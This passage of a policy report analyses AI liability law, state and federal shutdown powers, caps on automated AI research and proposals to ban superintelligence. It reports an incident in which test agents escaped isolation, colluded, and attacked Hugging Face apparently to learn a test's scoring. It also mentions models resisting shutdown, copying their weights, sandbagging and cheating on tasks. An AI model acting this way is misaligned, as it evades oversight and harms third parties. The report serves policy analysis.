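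Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that one large AI provider's contracts now make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can decide whether the developer or its customer ultimately pays, but it cannot bind the cold-storage company, which did not sign the contract. The bill had not passed as of November.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The bill was announced as a draft on 7 October, so its wording could change before Congress considers it.

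Under California's SB 813, a developer that is sued can offer a recognised verifier's audit as evidence of care, and the court decides how much weight to give it. In the vaccine case, an audit that had examined the agent's use of passwords might help the developer considerably, but one that had only checked whether the company kept its model weights secure would help very little.

### The European Union

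The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that date. The directive imposes strict liability for defective products, so a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, the claimant need only show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it.

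Research can defeat one of the company's main defences. In most member states, a producer escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A published paper describing the same failure would make this defence hard to argue, even if nobody at the company had read it. But the directive protects only individuals and excludes property used solely for business. The cold-storage company could not claim under it, though a patient who became ill after receiving a spoiled vaccine might be able to.

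A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission put forward in 2022, would have helped with claims based on fault. A claimant who proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care could have asked the court to presume that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output, if that was reasonably likely. This presumption might have allowed the vaccine claim to succeed, which failed because the test would have caught the problem only 40 per cent of the time. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses that need to prove fault must therefore rely on the separate laws of the 27 member states.

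## Emergency shutdown powers and limits on automated AI research

A shutdown order is meant to stop an AI system while it is still causing harm, whereas a lawsuit starts after the damage. Proposals for shutdown powers gained attention in legislatures after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running an internal test that prompted its models to attempt advanced cyberattacks, and between 11 and 13 July, agents built on those models escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

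Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a federal shutdown bill that two members of Congress introduced on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed a hack. The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, so the sponsors had begun work before the attack became public. California took longer to act than Congress but went further. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his return to the idea to growing public alarm about catastrophic harm.

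### California's recommendations

On 18 September Newsom signed an order that gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) lists four subjects the agency had to cover: evaluators working inside frontier companies, independent verification of the companies' safety documents, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of reportable incidents. The order directs state agencies and creates no rights enforceable in court.

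The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later. The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the experts as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Goldman was the first White House chief digital officer, Nelson had led the White House science office, and Reich had advised the US AI Safety Institute. Hadfield had co-written the 2023 proposal for licensed private regulators, and the report contains a similar scheme, in which the state sets standards and licensed verifiers turn them into tests.

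Everything in the report is a recommendation. Unless the legislature passes a law, California has no power to order a shutdown on these terms, and companies do not have to report how they divide their computing power. The table compares the main recommendations with the law in early December 2026.

| Subject | Current California law | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets minimum standards for all large developers |
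| Shutdown | No requirement | Developers keep a tested shutdown plan, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days in most cases; most reportable incidents involve death, injury or other harm | Within 48 hours in most cases, including any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt |
| AI research done by AI | Regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Quarterly figures on computing power, and state authority to cap the share used for this research |
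| Whistleblowers | Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks | Contractors and former employees as well |

The state standards could matter more than the emergency powers. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports the plan, says companies would have to prove that they comply. If a company could not, a court could bar it from developing any more models until it did. That would let California hold up a developer's work without an emergency, which SB 53 does not allow.

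CalMatters points out that the agency covered only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or harm to children. The report's co-authors reply that testing for other harms will be easier once auditors have credentials and access. They are probably right about access, but a team that can test whether an AI model would help someone build biological weapons may know little about discrimination in hiring. Legislators would therefore still have to write standards for those other harms and find people to apply them.

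### How a shutdown order would work

A developer would first have to show that it can shut down its own models. An independent evaluator would check the shutdown plan for ways it could fail, such as the model resisting, the model copying its weights elsewhere, or outsiders gaining access to the shutdown controls. This testing is necessary because a commercial model usually runs as many copies in several data centres, some of which belong to other companies, and a plan could omit one data centre and still look complete on paper.

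The state could issue an order of its own if the company was not already dealing with the danger. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, sets out the procedure:

1. Officials must have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of the model.
2. They choose the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat.
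3. The order takes effect immediately. The developer can challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction against it.
4. Officials rescind the order once the imminent danger has passed.
5. The Office of Emergency Services investigates what happened and updates its safety guidance.

If a company's agents were breaking into hospital networks, for instance, officials might order the company to cut the agents' internet access and leave the model running for other purposes. They would need a wider order if the agents could get back online. If the agents had already copied themselves to machines elsewhere, an order would stop only the copies the company controlled.

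The shutdown power would have done little about the Hugging Face attack. The attack was over by 13 July, a week before OpenAI traced it, and officials cannot order a company to stop something that neither they nor the company know about. If the 48 hours ran from the discovery on 20 July, OpenAI would have had to report by 22 July. A report then could have helped other companies check their systems, and officials could have asked whether OpenAI had contained the agents. Faster detection and reporting would help more than the shutdown power in an incident like this one. The power is better suited to an ongoing attack that a company refuses to stop.

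### Capping automated AI research

The agency added limits on recursive self-improvement, which Newsom's order did not ask for. Large developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. The aim is to ensure that people can still see and control how new models develop.

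A drafter would first have to define automated AI research. A developer with 100,000 chips might use 50,000 to serve customers and 30,000 to train its next model with methods its AI agents devised. Another 15,000 might run experiments the agents designed, and the last 5,000 might run the agents while they read papers, write code and plan the next experiment.

| What the statute counts | Chips | Share of the total |
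|---|---|---|
| The agents only | 5,000 | 5 per cent |
| The agents and their experiments | 20,000 | 20 per cent |
| The agents, their experiments and the training run | 50,000 | 50 per cent |

A 10 per cent cap would require no change under the first definition. The developer would have to halve its automated research under the second and cut the counted work by four-fifths under the third. The first definition leaves out the experiments, which use three times as many chips as the agents. The third could stop a company from training a model just because an agent had suggested one of the methods. The second fits the purpose best, but it requires someone to decide whether a person or an agent designed each experiment.

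Wiblin warns that companies could evade the cap by relabeling or outsourcing their work. A company could have an engineer approve each of the agents' experiments with a click, then call the experiments human research. It could classify work on a coding assistant as product development, although a better coding assistant also speeds up AI research. It could also pay another firm to run the agents.

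One remedy is to define the research by its purpose and likely effect. The statute could count any computing that an AI system uses to design, run or interpret work likely to improve a general-purpose model, unless a person made the substantive choices, but lawyers would argue about which choices were substantive. A stricter version would count all internal computing as automated research unless the company's records showed otherwise, and an independent verifier would check a random sample of jobs. To relabel its research, a company would then have to falsify records, which is riskier than reading a definition generously. But it would also have to record the purpose of every job, including thousands of harmless ones.

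Safety research makes the definition even harder to write. Agents can search other models for flaws, and a cap that counted this work would discourage it. But an exemption for safety research would be easy to abuse, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some respects and also a better research assistant. A legislature could set a separate limit for safety work and require companies to report it separately, so that a sudden increase would at least be visible.

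A cap on the share of computing used for automated research also allows more of that research as a company grows. Under a 10 per cent cap, a developer that expanded from 100,000 chips to 200,000 could increase the number it uses for automated research from 10,000 to 20,000. A fixed limit on the number of operations would prevent this, but it would go out of date much as compute thresholds do, because better agents get more research out of each operation.

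The state would also need a test for when the risk had become "unacceptable". A fixed trigger, such as 25 per cent of computing, would be predictable, but nobody has shown that research becomes dangerous at any particular share. Testing whether agents can finish a research project without help is closer to the concern, though models can score below their actual ability. Measurements showing that the company's progress had accelerated would be better evidence, but they might come too late. Heim and Koessler's approach to compute thresholds suggests a combination, in which a high share leads to closer examination and the cap depends on what the examiners find.

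Quarterly figures may be too slow. Wiblin suggests progress could become 2, 5, 10 or even 20 times faster once AI systems do essentially all AI research. At 10 times today's speed, three months would bring 30 months' worth of progress. He thinks this stage might begin as soon as mid-2027 if nobody slows it down. That is an advocate's forecast, and many researchers would put the date much later or doubt that progress would accelerate so sharply. The reports would be a small burden if he is wrong, so a legislature that is unsure who is right could still require them, along with immediate notice of any sharp rise in the share. The cap needs stronger evidence because it would stop companies from doing research.

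Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the report for including a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom's office instead describes the proposal as an authority to cap it. A cap of zero would amount to a ban, but officials would have to choose zero and defend that choice in court.

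### Constitutional objections

If California enacts these powers, companies may well challenge them in court. Wiblin expects claims about due process, free speech and regulation beyond the state's borders.

The due process objection applies mainly to the shutdown order, because the company would lose business before it had a hearing. American courts have allowed such losses in emergencies for more than a century. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let inspectors destroy food they considered rotten before giving the owner a hearing, since the owner could sue afterwards. An attack in progress resembles that case, but a prediction that a model may soon escape control is harder to verify than a claim that food is rotten, and a judge who made a mistake could not restore the customers the company had lost.

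The agency's safeguards address much of this objection. Requiring compelling evidence reduces the chance of error, and requiring the least restrictive measure reduces the loss if officials do err. The right to seek an injunction gives the company a hearing soon after the order. But a statute would have to define a "serious risk" of losing control, or companies could challenge it as vague. It would also need to give the judge access to independent technical advice. Otherwise the judge would have to choose between the state's experts and the company's within days.

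A company could argue that a shutdown order restricts speech, because its code and its model's answers are speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did. By that reasoning, California could probably stop a model from breaking into networks, but it would have much more difficulty defending an order against a model whose answers officials considered too persuasive. The speech objection is weaker against the compute reports, which consist of factual figures.

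A California order to shut down a San Francisco company's model could also cut off customers in Ohio who use copies running in a Texas data centre. The Supreme Court's decision on California's pork law would help the state defend such an order, since the Court tolerated large effects on out-of-state producers. But that law set conditions for sales inside California, while a complete shutdown would also stop use elsewhere. An order limited to Californian customers would be easier to defend, but it would not stop an AI agent attacking from Texas. The state has a better argument for a complete shutdown where the company controls the model from offices in California, as many frontier developers could.

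### When California could act

The legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office in January. He told CalMatters that he would work quickly with legislators on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Wiblin noticed that when Becerra welcomed the report, he also mentioned standards and independent verification but not the cap on automated research.

By default, a law that California passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. It could take effect on signature if two-thirds of each house passed it as an urgency measure. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, but a few of them could demand a weaker bill in return for their votes. The governor could instead call a special session, where a bill could pass with a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI audits,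 has urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

### Four federal proposals

Congress is considering three bills that would let the federal government delay, restrict or stop a frontier model, and Anthropic has circulated a draft of a fourth. None had become law by early December 2026.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill contains an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model's development or deployment, as well as duties on transparency and audits. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. It is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants the House to pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January.

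The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine a model before release for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November, according to MeriTalk, and it went to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

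Anthropic's proposal has the least official standing. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, describes it as an early, private draft that the company has shared with members of Congress.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Review | Penalty or other consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | A fast administrative hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, then federal courts in Washington, D.C. | Up to $10 million per violation per day; criminal liability for wilful violations |
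| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | Courts can normally review agency orders under general administrative law | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| American AI Security Act | A first release, or deployment after a substantial change | The NSA, under rules from the Commerce Department | The developer may deploy the model if the government misses its deadline | Deployment generally waits until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations |
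| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request | The judge decides before the government can halt the model | A court order against releasing or using the model |

The table's details on the FRONTIER Act come from Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), which covers the hearing, courts and penalties, and from BillTrack50's summary of the Secretary's power. For the AI Kill Switch Act, the trigger comes from TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* and the penalties from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

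Anthropic's draft gives a developer the most protection against a mistaken order, because no official could halt a model without first persuading a judge. It would also be the slowest in an emergency, though judges can issue temporary orders within hours. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary issues the order first and has to justify it afterwards, much as California's agency recommends. The AI Kill Switch Act generally allows a shutdown only after something has gone wrong. A model that escaped its developer's control would qualify before anyone was hurt, but a model about to help someone spread a virus might not.

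The AI Kill Switch Act might not apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast reports that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, and at least one of the models was unreleased. The attack arguably went beyond structured testing once OpenAI's agents escaped, but the requirement that a system be offered to others would still be an obstacle. A review before release, as in the American AI Security Act, would probably have come too late. The FRONTIER Act is a better fit because the Secretary could restrict a model during development.

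The daily fines also look less severe when compared with the companies' revenue. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. If one model brought in most of that, the developer would lose less by paying $20 million a day than by switching the model off. Criminal liability under the FRONTIER Act might therefore deter executives more than the fines would. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act aims to forbid companies to build superintelligence, which none of the four proposals would do.

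### The voluntary testing order and the June export controls

Federal policy in late 2026 relied on a voluntary arrangement. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to create a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence or advance approval, so companies can legally decline to take part.

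The executive order covers models with advanced hacking abilities. Officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark, and the NSA's director decides which models meet it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the public no way to find out where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently.

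That same month, the administration showed that it could take a model off the market without a new statute. It imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of both parties asked what the legal basis was, and a legal technology company sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider.

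This episode gives developers a reason to accept a narrowly limited shutdown law. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, though, officials could perhaps still use export controls by citing a different reason, such as competition with China.

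Any of these laws would also need officials who can judge technical evidence quickly, and the Commerce Department's testing centre is in poor condition. In June the White House told it to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre still had no permanent leader and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people think working closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence, but critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry. A developer challenging an emergency order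 would ask whether the evidence came from scientists or from the White House.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Congress could also prevent California from carrying out its plan. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have displaced state laws on AI model development for three years but left states free to regulate the models' use. A document from Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

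Supporters of preemption want one set of rules. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's announcement of the FRONTIER Act, Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasted the bill's uniform standards with a patchwork of fifty states' laws. Differing state laws do burden companies, but the burden is limited so far because only a few states have frontier safety laws and a company can often follow the strictest of them everywhere.

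Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn the states' minimum protections into a federal maximum, leaving states unable to respond to new dangers while Congress was deadlocked. California's 2026 report supports his point, because the state produced it about four months after the Hugging Face attack, while Congress had passed none of the bills introduced that summer.

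The FRONTIER Act replaced the three-year limit with a ban on states imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. States would keep their powers over consumer protection and children's safety. The ban would cover California's 48-hour reports and compulsory verification. Whether the bill would block California's shutdown power is less certain, because its exclusive emergency procedure applies to federal officials. A company could still argue that a state order conflicted with the federal system.

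On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would preempt only weaker state laws, creating "a federal floor". If Congress required incident reports within five days, California could keep a 48-hour deadline, but another state could not allow 15 days. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. By 26 November she had not published the revised text.

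A federal floor would leave courts to decide which law was stricter. For example, California might require reports only for loss of control, within 48 hours, while a federal law allowed five days but also covered thefts of model weights, so neither law would be stricter in every respect. Congress could avoid the dispute by letting states set stricter rules for each federal duty separately. The 48-hour deadline would then apply to loss of control and the five-day federal deadline to theft.

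Lieu has also said he would reject a federal ceiling, and he is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would set its own floor. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The House bills will lapse if Congress has not passed them by 3 January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. From that date, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers.

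## Banning or halting superintelligence by statute or treaty

Supporters of prohibition doubt that people could shut down a superintelligence even with the legal power to do so, so they want governments to stop anyone from building one. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. By December 2026, proposals for a ban included a detailed draft treaty and a bill in the US Congress, but neither had become law.

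### The case for prohibition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, has worked on the control of advanced AI for over two decades. Members of its Technical Governance Team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

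1. A superintelligence could escape human control and might cause human extinction.
2. Nobody knows a method that reliably prevents this.
3. Competition keeps any single company or country from stopping alone.
4. Governments therefore need a binding limit that applies to everyone.

Sceptics of the first premise object that nobody can estimate the danger of a system that does not exist. The draft cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey records only opinions, but Scher and colleagues reply that governments don't need a precise figure, since they already impose strict rules on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times less likely. That argument depends on taking a figure near 10 per cent seriously, so it won't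 persuade someone who thinks the surveys measure nothing.

The evidence for the second premise is that engineers cannot read a model's goals from the hundreds of billions of numbers that training adjusts, or write new goals into them. Companies also still fail at easier problems, such as stopping models from cheating on tasks. The main objection is that AI systems could do the missing safety research much faster than people. Scher and colleagues answer that researchers would have to trust these systems before anyone had shown them to be trustworthy, and that a system weak enough to be safe might be too weak to solve the problem. They concede that this approach might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now. The premise therefore describes current knowledge accurately, but it does not show that a solution is decades away.

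Anthropic relied on something like the third premise when it dropped its pledge to pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A developer with a six-month lead could still stop for three months, which might be long enough to repair a known fault. But they think solving the whole problem could take decades, so their answer to this objection depends on the second premise.

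A licensing system would also set a binding limit on everyone, so even if all three premises are true, prohibition follows only if regulators could not tell a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues believe regulators could not. Critics also object to the drawbacks of a halt. Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean forgoing useful technology, giving up the American lead and creating monitoring powers that governments could abuse. They reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That reply holds only if somebody could control it, which their second premise makes doubtful.

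### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft borrows its structure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its authors describe its numbers as guesses. Under Article I, each country would promise not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other countries could later join. A technical body would run inspections and propose changes, and either the United States or China could veto its decisions.

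Article IV limits training compute:

| Training compute, in operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in advance |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, unless the technical body grants an exception |
| Above 10^23, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

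The prohibition would start at a tenth of the training compute the EU uses as its threshold for systemic risk, and a hundredth of what California uses for a frontier model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that level. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. For a training run in the middle band, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

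Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, countries would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. The authors calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so cheating with one small undeclared cluster would be slow. A hundred such clusters could perform 10^24 operations in a week if they could train one model together over the internet. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. They could check how chips were being used with cameras, by measuring power use and by rerunning a sample of the declared work. Data centres could continue to serve existing models.

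The research restrictions in Article VIII are the most controversial part. They would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to train a model across scattered clusters. Without them, a compute limit would soon fail if the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years, well below the prohibited level, and consumer computers might eventually be enough.

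A research ban restricts what people may publish and teach. The draft cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Courts have not settled whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing AI methods would apply to a much larger field and would face a First Amendment challenge.

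Countries would enforce the research ban under Article IX by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. The authors count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, few enough to track. Monitoring research more widely would be harder, because around 70,000 people attend the main conferences and a researcher can develop a new idea without a large facility.

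If a country broke the agreement, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then escalate to unspecified means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, and concentrating chips in known places would make them easier to disable. This escalation is the riskiest part of the plan, because sabotaging a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Under Article III, the Executive Council approves surprise inspections and acts only by consensus, so on its face either of the two leading members could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly compensates by protecting each country's own intelligence gathering.

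Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for the agreement and propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

### A Narrow Path and the red lines call

*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year prohibition on superintelligence, whereas the ban in MIRI's draft would last until governments judged the danger to be over. A fixed term is easier to explain to voters, but the science may not be ready when it ends. *A Narrow Path* also relies less on compute alone. It would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of their environment, and require licenses for other advanced AI development. Those bans target the danger more directly than a limit on computing operations does, but inspectors would find them harder to verify.

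The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched in September 2025, is less detailed and has much broader support. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including Bengio, Russell, Senator Wiener and OpenAI's chief scientist. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that no country would permit. The organisers' examples include AI control of nuclear weapons, AI systems that copy themselves without authorisation, and systems that people cannot switch off. The campaign endorses no particular list, which helps explain why both AI companies' staff and their critics signed.

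IDAIS's earlier *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, went further and would require developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross a red line. Under such a rule, uncertainty about whether a system would cross one would be a reason not to release it.

The red lines call asked governments for an agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its organisers' own plan for that date was only that the UN General Assembly would welcome a set of red lines and invite negotiations, or that a group of willing countries would announce treaty talks. Neither appears to have happened by early December. On 24 November, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global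 framework for AI risks within a year, which implies that none existed yet.

EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI the next day, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions. Russia had proposed the draft, and CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) describes its main concerns as widening access to the technology and preventing a few companies or countries from monopolising it. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations, so adoption would not oblige any state to limit AI development.

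### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the 2025 call for prohibition in a March 2026 draft bill on data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). On 3 September, he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to enact such a prohibition, and they unveiled it on 23 September.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need the department's approval before deployment. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced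 dissolution.

The sponsors define superintelligence by what a system can do, and they narrowed the definition during September. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, that might have included models already on sale. The release accompanying the bill, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity.

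A court would struggle to apply either part of this definition to a finished model. Suppose a model outperforms a typical adult in 80 of 100 tested subjects and outperforms specialists in 30. It exceeds human performance in most domains when compared with the typical adult but not with specialists, and the result also depends on which subjects were chosen. Nobody can safely test whether a model could destroy humanity, so a judge would have to rely on what experts inferred from narrower tests. A defendant facing 20 years in prison would also have a strong argument that the statute was void for vagueness.

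A court could not test a model that has not been built. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to regulate by capability, but for this reason they use compute. Prosecutors might instead charge a company with attempting to build superintelligence. Several companies have announced that goal, which would help prove intent, but prosecutors would still have to show that a particular training run was a substantial step towards it.

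MIRI's draft avoids the problem by treating any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence (Article II), though its definition of superintelligence resembles the second part of the bill's. Congress could not simply copy this presumption into a criminal statute, because the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a jury may not presume intent when it is an element of the crime. Congress could, however, make training above a stated number of operations an offence in itself. The bill's temporary pause could work this way if "advanced AI" had a measurable definition. A court could then enforce the pause without deciding what superintelligence is.

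Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it. It would bind only people and companies within American jurisdiction, so it also directs the government to seek international agreements.

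### How a treaty becomes binding

A treaty usually passes through five stages:

1. Governments negotiate a text.
2. They sign it. A country that has signed should not undermine the treaty's purpose, but the main duties do not yet bind it.
3. Each country ratifies it under its own constitution. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent.
4. The treaty enters into force, often after a stated number of countries have ratified it.
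5. Each country passes whatever domestic laws it needs to make companies and individuals comply.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. In 1998, Congress passed the law that applied it to American companies. On that schedule, a superintelligence treaty signed in 2027 would not bind American developers until about 2032. Governments can move faster when they want to. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water entered into force about two months after it was signed. The Senate would be a serious obstacle. If every senator voted, a treaty would need 67 votes, 11 more than the 56 Democrats expected there in January could provide.

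### Nuclear and chemical weapons as precedents

Supporters of a treaty often cite nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. AI chips have some of the features that make such monitoring possible. The chips are expensive, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, and large clusters use a great deal of electricity. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

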